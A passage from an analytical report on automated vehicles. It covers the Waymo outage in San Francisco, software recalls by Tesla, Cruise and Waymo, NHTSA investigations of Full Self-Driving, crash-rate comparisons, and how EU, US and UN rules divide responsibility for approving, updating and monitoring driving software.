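Marking a blackout on a map would not have helped with any of these. The underlying problem is that one event can disable many cars at once, while the company has staffed its help desk for unrelated incidents. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators should now demand proof that a fleet could handle an earthquake. This seems a better test than asking whether the company has fixed the last failure.

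### Signals, markings and digital messages

Automated vehicles get much of their information about the road from what human drivers look at, such as traffic lights, signs and painted lines. This is a large advantage for cities because a road authority can slow every car on a street by changing a sign, without any manufacturer's permission, as long as the software reads signs correctly.

Police officers can also direct traffic by hand, which the software has handled less well. Waymo's recall in November 2026 covered cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* also describes a Waymo taxi that tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car weaves across a motorway with its lights on to hold back traffic. The integrated system proximity framework puts law enforcement towards the distal end of the row for people, but an officer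 directing traffic by hand is about as proximal as a traffic light.

Traffic lights can also send digital messages giving their current colour and the time until the next change. Audi began showing drivers such countdowns in Las Vegas in 2016, and many Dutch traffic lights exchange data with emergency vehicles and phone apps. These services mostly inform people or adjust the lights. Driverless cars that depend on such messages to cross a junction are still mostly limited to trials.

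Digital messages would have been of limited help in San Francisco. A transmitter on a traffic light would have lost power along with the light unless it had a battery. The city's traffic centre could have sent a list of junctions where the lights were out, but only if a network was working and the cars accepted messages from the city.

San Francisco already sends automated-vehicle companies digital messages asking them to keep cars away from an emergency. On the evening of the power cut, it sent two about a fire near Grant Avenue, at 5.32 and 5.37 pm. A Waymo taxi still blocked a fire crew heading to the fire, and at 5.53 a dispatcher was on hold with the company. The messages went to the operator, whose staff or systems had to turn them into instructions for the cars. A California law passed in 2024 provides for "emergency geofencing", which lets emergency services order vehicles out of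 an area. At the March hearing, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 30-second response the law requires with the 50-minute wait in December.

### Platoons, mixed traffic and gaps between controllers

It is harder to tell who is in control when several vehicles act together. In a truck platoon, lorries follow one another closely, and those behind copy the leader's braking and acceleration over a wireless link. Platooning has mostly been limited to trials, and Daimler gave up on it in 2019 after finding smaller fuel savings than it had hoped. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues at Delft analysed platoons in terms of meaningful human control in 2018, because a platoon separates the person who sees the road from most of the vehicles that respond to it.

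At 80 kilometres an hour, lorries travelling half a second apart have a gap of about 11 metres. A driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 33 metres before braking. If the link fails, the driver of the second lorry may be unable to prevent a collision, even if she is alert and has her foot over a working brake pedal.

The lead driver can see further ahead but knows little about the lorries behind. Suppose she brakes hard for something in the road, and the third lorry has a heavy load and worn brakes. Its owner knew about the brakes, the software supplier chose the gap, and the lead driver decided when to brake. Each may have acted reasonably on what they knew, but nobody had combined this information. If each lorry transmitted its braking ability, the software could widen the gaps or put the lorry with the weakest brakes in front.

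City traffic has no leader. In 2020, Calvert and Mecacci described mixed urban traffic, in which people and automated vehicles share the streets, as a single control system with human and technical parts. During the power cut, the parts of this system didn't coordinate. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. Waymo let passengers finish their trips instead of stopping service at once, which was considerate to the passengers but kept cars in the affected area. Its agents answered requests in turn, while the emergency services knew which streets they needed but could reach Waymo only through a busy phone line.

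Oversight has similar gaps. San Francisco cannot regulate robotaxis because California regulates them at state level. When Waymo applied to expand, San Diego's public transport agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trams, citing the December power cut. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission ruled in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that the objection fell outside this procedure because the Department of Motor Vehicles, another state agency, judges whether the cars can drive safely. The commission had asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and it approved the expansion in August 2026. By then Waymo was active in 15 American cities, and its cars still encountered situations they were not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

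SFMTA has proposed that the state require each operator to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult local agencies about it, and test it with them in joint exercises. Such an exercise could measure how long a fire dispatcher waits for the operator to answer while several hundred cars need remote assistance.

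## Software recalls and whether they restored control

When a company recalls its driving software in the United States, it has to report to NHTSA, the federal safety regulator, what was wrong, what it changed and how many vehicles the change covers. Recalls are therefore some of the best public evidence on whether explicit distal updating works. The company usually repairs the software wirelessly, sometimes before it files the report. If NHTSA later doubts the repair, it can open a "recall query" to check it.

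The table covers three recalls and two investigations of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD).

| Case | Fault in control | From first sign to fix | Vehicles | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot, recalled December 2023 | Weak checks on whether drivers were supervising | Seven and a half years from the Williston crash | 2,031,220 | 20 crashes in repaired cars by May 2024; recall query |
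| Cruise, recalled November 2023 | A taxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it | Five weeks | 950 | Cruise closed its driverless service |
| Waymo, recalled December 2025 | Taxis set off while school buses were still stopped | Eight weeks | 3,067 | More passings; recall query in November 2026 |
| FSD in poor visibility, under investigation | Late or missing warnings when the cameras could not see well | Seven months from a fatal crash to the start of work on an update | About 2.4 million | NHTSA deepened its investigation in March 2026 |
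| FSD traffic violations, investigation opened October 2025 | Cars ran red lights and entered oncoming lanes | Not known | About 2.9 million | Tesla acted on one problem junction |

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled every car it had built with any version of Autopilot. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing report of the investigation that led to the recall, covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Investigators excluded 489 because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated to the suspected defect. The remaining 467 included at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part.

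NHTSA concluded that drivers became confident in Autopilot because it did so much of the driving and was so easy to switch on, but that its checks on their attention were weak. Tesla conceded in its recall report that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". But it did not agree with NHTSA's findings about driver monitoring, according to Electrek (2024), and agreed only to add more warnings.

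NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the remedy's five parts. Tesla enlarged the warning text and moved it higher on the screen in two models. It increased monitoring just after a driver switches Autopilot on, and made the attention checks stricter as a car approaches traffic lights or stop signs away from motorways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added a setting that cancels automatic steering and cruise control together, to address a kind of mode confusion. Without it, a driver who turns the wheel by accident can cancel the steering but leave cruise control on, so the car keeps its speed with nobody steering.

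By 1 May 2024, four and a half months after the recall, the update had reached 1,821,966 cars, or 90% of those recalled, while more than 200,000 were still running the old software. Very few physical repairs could reach so many cars so quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) puts the share of cars updated at 99% in January 2026, which left 23,728 without the update.

NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024, after finding 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. They fell into the same three groups as the earlier ones:

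| Type of crash | Before the recall | With the new software |
|---|---|---|
| The car hit something ahead | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| The car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| The driver cancelled the steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The first group did not shrink relative to the second, as would be expected if the new warnings had made drivers much more attentive, since a warning to watch the road does little to prevent a loss of grip. However, 20 crashes are too few to rule out a modest improvement. The crash totals are also inconclusive because they do not account for how far people drove, so NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy.

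When NHTSA's test centre covered the cabin camera, engineers could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The setting meant to reduce mode confusion was off by default in cars that received the update after sale, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla had also released separate updates to address skidding and high-speed crashes in turn lanes, and NHTSA asked why these were not part of the recall.

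NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion by December 2026. Evidence from 2024 suggests that the recall added reminders but did not address the mismatch NHTSA had identified. Despite the NTSB's recommendation after the Williston crash, drivers could still use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and were asked to pay more attention there.

### Cruise's recall after a pedestrian was dragged

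Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, repaired its software much faster, but left almost no evidence of whether the repair worked. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

According to the recall report Cruise filed that November, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. It was designed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, which is usually sensible, as the stalled taxis in the San Francisco power cut showed. With the new software, a taxi stays where it is after a collision like the one in October. This fix doesn't require the car to detect a person underneath it, so it should work even if the sensors miss someone again.

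Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule used earlier for fatal crashes, its taxis would have had to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision to show from experience alone that the rate had fallen. They never drove that far, because California had suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding for robotaxis in December 2024.

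The case also exposes an assumption in operational process design that information about a crash reaches the people who can act on it. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, so a regulator relying on them would have known about an unlucky collision but not about the manoeuvre that needed fixing.

### Waymo's school bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. A software update caused Waymo's taxis to set off too early after slowing or stopping for these buses, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the recall form the company submitted to NHTSA.

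The software already had a feature to keep taxis from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses, and it had not caused this problem before. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Some taxis now calculated that they were in the bus's way and drove off to make room.

People reasonably want taxis to let buses through and to stay still while children may be crossing. When Waymo's engineers changed a prediction method elsewhere in the software, they unintentionally gave letting buses through priority over staying still for children, which is an example of implicit distal updating.

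Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, when a taxi slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and kept going. Engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that such events had become more frequent. On 30 October, a company committee approved releasing a repair outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over getting out of its way. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after finishing the repair. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

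Waymo's taxis continued to pass school buses illegally. The Austin school district counted 19 cases that autumn, five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the software, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and kept the service running. In January 2026, its taxis passed two more Austin buses within three days, one of them on a route for children with special needs.

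On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations occurred after the company finished the repair. NHTSA has not released the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The majority is weaker evidence that the repair failed than it seems, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months before the repair and schools had much longer to record violations afterwards. Even so, a complete repair should have left very few.

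At least one later passing, in Austin on 12 January, had a different immediate cause. The remote assistant wrongly told the car that there was no active school bus in front of it, and the new priority rule can't help when that happens. Some passings may also predate the faulty release. Education Week (2026) reports nine in Atlanta since May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blames, but does not date each one.

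St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that Waymo, replying to the new query, said it had received no school bus citation since March. This is substantial evidence of improvement. The 12 citations in the recall report came within about seven weeks. At that rate, Waymo would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. Citations miss some passings, since someone has to record the taxi and then issue a ticket. But if the improvement is real, it seems to date from the spring, which suggests that something other than the November repair completed the fix. Waymo could help settle this by publishing what else it changed over the winter.

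### The Full Self-Driving investigations

NHTSA has been examining two problems with FSD. The older investigation concerns glare, fog and dust. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and sent its cars software meant to detect when the cameras' view was impaired. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which that software failed to detect this or warned the driver only just before impact.

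The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Investigators added six more incidents to examine.

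Tesla has said publicly that it found a way to process camera signals that eliminates the glare problem. In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for the evidence, including which cars can use the method. The agency also asks how Tesla defines "regressions", a term that appears often in the company's internal documents, and requests everything connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us".

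In the same letter, NHTSA raises the possibility that the drivers did not know that FSD could no longer detect its surroundings well, or that it was up to them to act. If so, these cars failed the tracing condition as well as the tracking one. A driver who accepts that she must supervise can still fail to realize when she needs to act, particularly since glare that impairs a camera may not affect her own eyes.

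The second investigation concerns traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) listed 58 incidents when the investigation opened in October 2025, involving 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars drove through red lights, a few of them after coming to a complete stop. Others turned into oncoming lanes or crossed double yellow lines. The driver is responsible for obeying the law throughout, and NHTSA is examining whether the car's sudden moves leave her enough time to prevent a violation. A driver whose car has stopped at a red light has little reason to expect it to move before the light changes.

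Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understood that Tesla had taken action. Whether that action also protects people elsewhere depends on what Tesla changed. If it corrected how the software reads that arrangement of signals, the fix should also work at similar junctions, but if it only adjusted the data for that junction, the same fault could appear at another one. In December 2025, NHTSA followed up with detailed questions about how FSD detects signals, signs and lane markings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

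### Which feedback route was faster

Waymo repaired its software within eight weeks of the first known event, while the Autopilot recall came 18 months after NHTSA had begun the second, more detailed stage of its investigation. Direct feedback from traffic to designers may not be the only reason Waymo was faster, because the media and NHTSA were also drawing attention to the problem. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* recounts that an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a taxi driving round a stopped school bus in September 2025. NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo on 17 October because of media reports, and Waymo approved the repair 13 days later. The dates do not show whether its engineers would have been as quick without that attention.

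Agreement about the fault probably mattered more than the route. Waymo never argued that its taxis should drive past school buses, while Tesla disputed that weak driver monitoring had caused the Autopilot crashes, much as it had defended its video games. Waymo also owns its fleet, so it doesn't have to persuade customers to accept an update or more warnings.

Direct feedback also depends on the manufacturer noticing what happened. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes involving FSD. It may have learned of the fatal crash of November 2023 only months later, which would explain why work on the update started so late. Calvert and colleagues draw this feedback as a single arrow from traffic to designers, but in practice somebody has to build the system that finds the crashes and check that it finds them all.

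### Causes, symptoms and temporary limits

Some updates seem to have worked. In July 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into Teslas that braked unexpectedly, judging the hazard low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla had sent out new software in early 2022. According to the Chinese news site TMTPost (2026), there were about 300 reports when the investigation began, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. This fall is probably too large to be explained by owners tiring of complaining.

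Actually Smart Summon, which lets an owner call a car across a car park, took more attempts to fix. NHTSA recorded 159 incidents of minor damage and no injuries before deciding that six updates had dealt with the problem, according to Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents*. In both cases, the fault was in what the car did, so engineers could tell from its behaviour whether they had fixed it. Autopilot's fault lay partly in how drivers responded to a car that worked well most of the time, which is harder to correct with software and to check.

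When the cause of a fault is hard to fix, a company can restrict where the car drives. In the spring of 2026, Waymo found that on faster roads its taxis might slow down for a flooded lane but fail to stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). It had no permanent repair ready, so it tightened its weather limits and changed its maps. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall states that every affected vehicle had these interim measures by 20 April, more than two weeks before Waymo filed the recall. A similar NHTSA notice records that Waymo also restricted motorway driving after its taxis proved able to enter closed construction zones and continue at speed.

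Such limits do not fix the underlying fault, but unlike many repairs, they work even before engineers understand the cause. They only help on the roads they cover, however. The taxis that got stuck in San Francisco that November were on flooded city streets, whereas the recall had concerned faster roads.

Tesla could have limited Autopilot to motorways in the same way, which would probably have done more to prevent crashes on other roads than enlarging the warning text. But this would also have taken away a feature that customers had paid for and used every day, while Waymo only lost some fares. A carmaker therefore has more reason than a robotaxi operator to choose warnings, even where a restriction would be safer.

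### What reported crashes leave out

NHTSA learns about most of these crashes from manufacturers, complaints and the press, and its definition of a relevant crash has varied. In its Autopilot query, NHTSA asked for crashes in which the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In the FSD visibility investigation, it used 15 seconds. A crash that happened 20 seconds after the driver switched the system off would meet only the Autopilot definition.

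A crash with the system on is not necessarily a failure of the system. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reports a crash in which the driver had overridden FSD. But excluding every such crash would be a mistake, because the Autopilot investigation found that drivers sometimes override the steering unintentionally.

Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of crash they are looking at. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla had redacted the reasons they were there. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reports three others in federal records, where redactions again limit what the public can learn. These five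 reports justify investigation, but they don't show whether FSD is getting safer or more dangerous.

Crash reports also leave out failures that don't cause a crash. Waymo's school bus fault caused no collisions, and 41 of the 58 incidents in the investigation of traffic-law violations by Tesla's FSD were complaints that involved no crash. If NHTSA had waited for crashes, it would have had no case against Waymo and a much weaker one against Tesla.

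### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The fleets whose failures this section describes drive a great many miles, and Waymo's cars injure people much less often than human drivers do. At the time of the school bus recall, Waymo reported 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer accidents involving pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In a study published earlier in 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found similar reductions over 56.7 million driverless miles, compared with human crash rates in the areas where the taxis operate.

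These are Waymo's own analyses, but the differences are large and injuries are common enough to measure over these distances. The evidence on deaths is weaker because deaths are much rarer.

Tesla has a much weaker case for FSD's safety. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reports that senators have asked the company to support that claim. In a letter to NHTSA that June, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims "weak and misleading". Even if the statistics are correct, a crash rate for FSD measures the car and its supervising driver together. When the driver brakes for a red light that the car was about to run, she may prevent a crash that would have counted against FSD. Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, and may do so mostly where driving is easy.

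An overall crash rate is also a poor way to judge a single update. The August 2025 release made Waymo's taxis worse around school buses but did not change the injury figures, because no taxi hit anyone. Comparing how often taxis and human drivers pass stopped buses would be more useful. People do it too, as several did in Austin on 12 January. Waymo's Safety Board looked at figures for human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the company left them out of its recall report.

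## How law divides responsibility between manufacturers and governments

Waymo finished repairing its school bus software more than three weeks before it filed the recall. American law allowed this because federal regulators do not approve driving software, either before a vehicle goes on sale or when the manufacturer later changes it. In the European Union, a public authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale, and the manufacturer must return to that authority with any update that affects what was approved. Both systems leave most of the daily work to manufacturers, and differ mainly in when a government can intervene and how much it knows by then.

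| Duty | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the vehicle | A national authority, before sale | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle; some states also require permits for driverless cars |
| Approve an update | The same authority, if the update affects something it approved | Nobody at federal level |
| Monitor vehicles in use | The manufacturer, which reports to the authority | The manufacturer, which reports serious crashes to NHTSA |
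| Order a change | National authorities and the European Commission | NHTSA through recalls; states through permits |
| Pay for harm | The manufacturer if the product was defective, alongside national rules for owners and insurers | Whoever a court finds liable, mostly under state law |

### Approval before sale

A carmaker that wants to sell in the EU applies to the approval authority of one member state, such as the RDW in the Netherlands. The authority, or a testing organisation it appoints, examines a sample vehicle and the manufacturer's documents. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) normally makes approval in one member state valid in all of them. But if the rules do not yet cover a technology, one authority can approve it provisionally for its own country, and the others choose whether to accept it. Tesla sought Dutch approval for Full Self-Driving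 (Supervised) partly by this route, so other countries have been accepting it one at a time.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA tests samples afterwards. The standards cover brakes, lights and crash protection, but not how driving software should behave in traffic. Some states fill part of this gap. California requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles before a driverless car can carry the public, and another from its Public Utilities Commission before the operator can charge fares. A car with driver assistance needs neither, because the law treats the person behind the wheel as the driver.

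Many of the EU's technical rules come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum also includes countries outside Europe. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, keeps the driver responsible at all times. The manufacturer declares what each feature can do and whether it works on highways, other roads or both. The authority then audits the design, and testers drive the car on a track and on public roads.

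Regulation 171 allows for the fact that driver assistance will sometimes fail. A system "shall" meet some requirements every time, but only "shall aim to" meet others, such as respecting right-of-way rules. The regulation relies on drivers staying involved to make up for what the software misses. That is a lot to expect, given that drivers in the field studies paid less attention within weeks. The regulation's introduction warns that the better a system is, the less its driver is likely to supervise it.

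UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system for motorways. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour, and since 2023 it has allowed up to 130. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must bring itself to a stop, normally starting no sooner than ten seconds after the request. Most drivers need less time than that to take over.

UNECE officials expect a broader regulation for automated driving systems, No. 185, to enter into force in January 2027. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement on vehicle rules voted on it in June 2026, all in favour, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives the parties six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13, do so.

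Parties to the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to it, but they voted for the same rules under a separate 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition, and they still have to write those rules into their own law. China has said it will model its national standard on the global text, according to All About Industries' *UN Releases Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles*. In the United States, NHTSA is so far updating voluntary guidance, with public comments open until July 2027.

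Regulation 185 contains few pass-or-fail tests. It relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale, according to UN meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Gardner (2026) explains in *UN automated driving regulation* that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. A fleet can therefore have a lower crash rate than local drivers and still fail to meet the standard.

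Britain set a very similar standard in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act also requires a named company, the authorised self-driving entity, to take responsibility for how a vehicle drives itself. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how the car drives while the automation is on. This legally protects the user from becoming a moral crumple zone, but only if the automation has passed the government's self-driving test. A driver supervising a Level 2 car remains fully responsible. Gardner noted that, as of July 2026, the government still had to write the secondary legislation to put the system into practice.

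### Approving a later update

A car's software may change many times after an authority approves the type. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the Spanish edition of UN Regulation No. 156, requires the manufacturer to determine before each release whether the update affects an approved system, adds or enables a function the car did not have at approval, or makes earlier test results inapplicable. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer applies to have the approval extended or replaced. If not, the manufacturer records its reasoning and can release the update without asking the authority.

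The manufacturer decides which updates the authority examines, and the authority mainly checks the manufacturer's procedure. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, inspects a company's management system and interviews its staff, according to its *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. A company that passes receives a certificate for up to three years, which the agency can withdraw if the company stops complying. The EU has applied Regulation 156 in stages since 2022, and in July 2026 extended it to all new complete vehicles whose makers send out updates that affect approved features.

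This arrangement works better when a manufacturer edits a rule than when it retrains software, because the manufacturer can declare only the effects it knows about. Under Regulation 156, a manufacturer might well have recorded the software release that caused Waymo's school bus fault as an ordinary improvement. The regulation requires manufacturers to check for effects on connected systems and to confirm that each update passed its tests, but usually nobody outside the company repeats those tests.

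A more modest benefit of the regulation is a record of software versions, which may matter a good deal to investigators. Manufacturers must keep a register of the approved software before and after each update, and inspectors must be able to read the relevant version or identification number from the car. Such a register would have let NHTSA find out when Tesla released its poor-visibility update and which cars had it.

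Owners get less from it. The manufacturer must be able to tell them what an update is for and which functions it changes, but does not have to check that they understand. This requirement does little to satisfy the tracing condition.

Approval also has to fit with the law on vehicles that are already registered. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, showed an update passing from the manufacturer to the approval authority and then to cars on the road. He listed the last step as an open problem because some national registration laws did not allow a manufacturer to change an approved feature of a car somebody already owned.

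China has put tighter limits on updates. In February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator told carmakers to file wireless updates with the government before releasing them, and to get approval first for any that changed a car's main technical parameters or added automated driving. A Xiaomi car crashed shortly after its driver-assistance system had been in use, killing three people. Weeks later, in April, officials told carmakers to release updates less often and stop using customers as beta testers.

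Fewer releases would let each version build up more miles before the next replaces it, so dangerous faults would be easier to detect statistically. But each release would also contain more changes, so engineers would find it harder to tell which change caused a problem.

### One update through two legal systems

Suppose the manufacturer in the earlier example wants to extend its motorway assistance to city streets. The car has the same cameras, brakes and pedals, and the driver must still supervise.

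In the EU, the manufacturer's own review under Regulation 156 should identify this as a change to an approved system. Under Regulation 171, the manufacturer had declared that its lane keeping worked on highways, which the regulation defines as roads with a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The manufacturer must now also declare other roads and notify the authority that approved the car.

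The authority can accept the change based on the documents alone, require more tests or decide that the car needs a new approval. It would have good reason to require tests here. If the feature will also turn at junctions, for example, the manufacturer must have designed it to respond to traffic lights, stop signs and crossing traffic, which mattered little on a motorway. If the authority is satisfied, it extends the approval and informs the other countries. The manufacturer then sends out the update. If the change affects the figures in its next yearly report, the manufacturer must list the old and new versions separately.

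In the United States, a manufacturer does not have to apply for approval before extending a driver-assistance feature from motorways to city streets. It can send the update to every customer as soon as it decides the feature is ready. Federal law forbids the manufacturer to disable equipment that a safety standard requires, such as brake lights, but no federal standard restricts driver assistance to motorways. After the release, NHTSA can study crash reports and complaints, open an investigation and seek a recall.

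Tesla's experience shows how much outcomes can differ between legal systems. It began releasing FSD Beta for American city streets in October 2020 and made it available to every North American buyer of the package in November 2022. Three months later, it recalled about 363,000 cars because the software could break traffic law at junctions, for example by rolling through stop signs. Dutch drivers did not receive a version of the system until April 2026.

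Approval accounts for only part of this gap of several years, because Regulation 171 came into force only in September 2024 and Tesla also had to adapt its software to European roads. American drivers and the people around them did encounter the early faults first. But those drivers also used a feature that many of them valued for years before Europeans could, and Tesla used their driving data to improve the version that Europeans later received.

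A driverless taxi would face more obstacles in America than the supervised car. In California, the operator needs approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles before extending service to new areas or kinds of road, and the Public Utilities Commission reviews passenger safety. Germany goes further. A federal agency, the KBA, approves the vehicle, and a state authority must separately approve each area where it operates. This gives somebody with local knowledge a say, which San Diego's transport agency wanted when it objected to Waymo's expansion.

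### Monitoring vehicles in use

All these systems depend on manufacturers to find out what their vehicles are doing. Under Regulation 171, a manufacturer must tell the approval authority as soon as practical about any crash it learns of in which certain safety devices, such as airbags, deployed or someone needed medical help. It must then investigate whether driver assistance contributed. If the design needs correcting, the authority must inform its counterparts in other countries.

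The European duty to report a crash applies only if the system was on at the time of the crash or in the five seconds before it. NHTSA's standing order on crash reports uses 30 seconds, so a crash eight seconds after the driver switched the system off would appear in American reports but might be missing from European ones. The shorter period excludes more crashes that had nothing to do with the automation, but also some in which the driver took over too late to recover.

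Near misses and traffic violations do not trigger an incident report under Regulation 171, so the authority may never learn that a car ran a red light if it hit nobody. The yearly report covers distance driven, system failures and the number of times the car had to respond to an unavailable driver. It also includes the share of distance driven with the driver's chosen speed limit set above the one the system had detected, as it was before the Williston crash. These figures can reveal a growing problem without a crash, but they arrive only once a year, while an update can reach a whole fleet in days.

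European Union rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use. Since July 2026, Californian police have been able to issue a notice to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice carries no fine, but it goes on record with the agency that controls the company's permit. The notices would record many of the failures that crash reports miss, if an officer sees them.

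Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires the keeper of a driverless vehicle to have a *technical supervisor* available while it is operating, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and authorise manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. If it cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, for instance because a parked lorry blocks its lane, it stops and proposes an alternative to the supervisor.

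This law comes closer than most to requiring somebody who meets the tracing condition, because the supervisor must be technically qualified and has legally defined duties. But the employer decides how many vehicles she supervises, so the law does not guarantee that she can do the job when 50 of them need her at once. If the employer assigns her too many, she could become a crumple zone, blamed for failures she had little control over.

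The role of remote staff is much less settled in the new UN rules. At a meeting in Sydney in October 2026, whose papers GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the United Kingdom proposed agreeing on definitions of remote driving, remote assistance and fleet management before writing any new requirements. It also suggested considering how a vehicle should behave when expected remote help does not arrive, as happened to hundreds of taxis in the San Francisco power cut. At the same meeting, the European Commission proposed that companies prepare an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures.

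### Who can order a change

European authorities can withdraw their approval of a type of car, which stops the manufacturer from selling more cars of that type. They can also order the manufacturer to correct or recall cars already on the road. The European Commission can carry out its own checks and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. The EU gave the Commission these powers in 2018, after the Volkswagen emissions scandal showed how little some national authorities did to check the companies whose cars they had approved.

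NHTSA can order a recall, but the manufacturer can contest the order, and the agency may then have to prove in court that a safety defect exists. The agency usually negotiates instead, as it did over Autopilot, and may have to accept a weaker remedy.

A government is in a stronger position when companies need its permit to operate. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after one of the company's taxis dragged a pedestrian. The state did not have to prove a defect in court before stopping the driverless service. Britain's 2024 Act also lets ministers suspend or change an authorisation, and fine the responsible company.

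Permits work best when the operator owns its vehicles. If a regulator suspended the approval of a driver-assistance system in two million private cars, it would need the manufacturer's help to switch the feature off, and the owners would have good reason to complain about losing something they had bought. A suspension is therefore politically harder for these cars, even though their drivers are the worst at supervising them.

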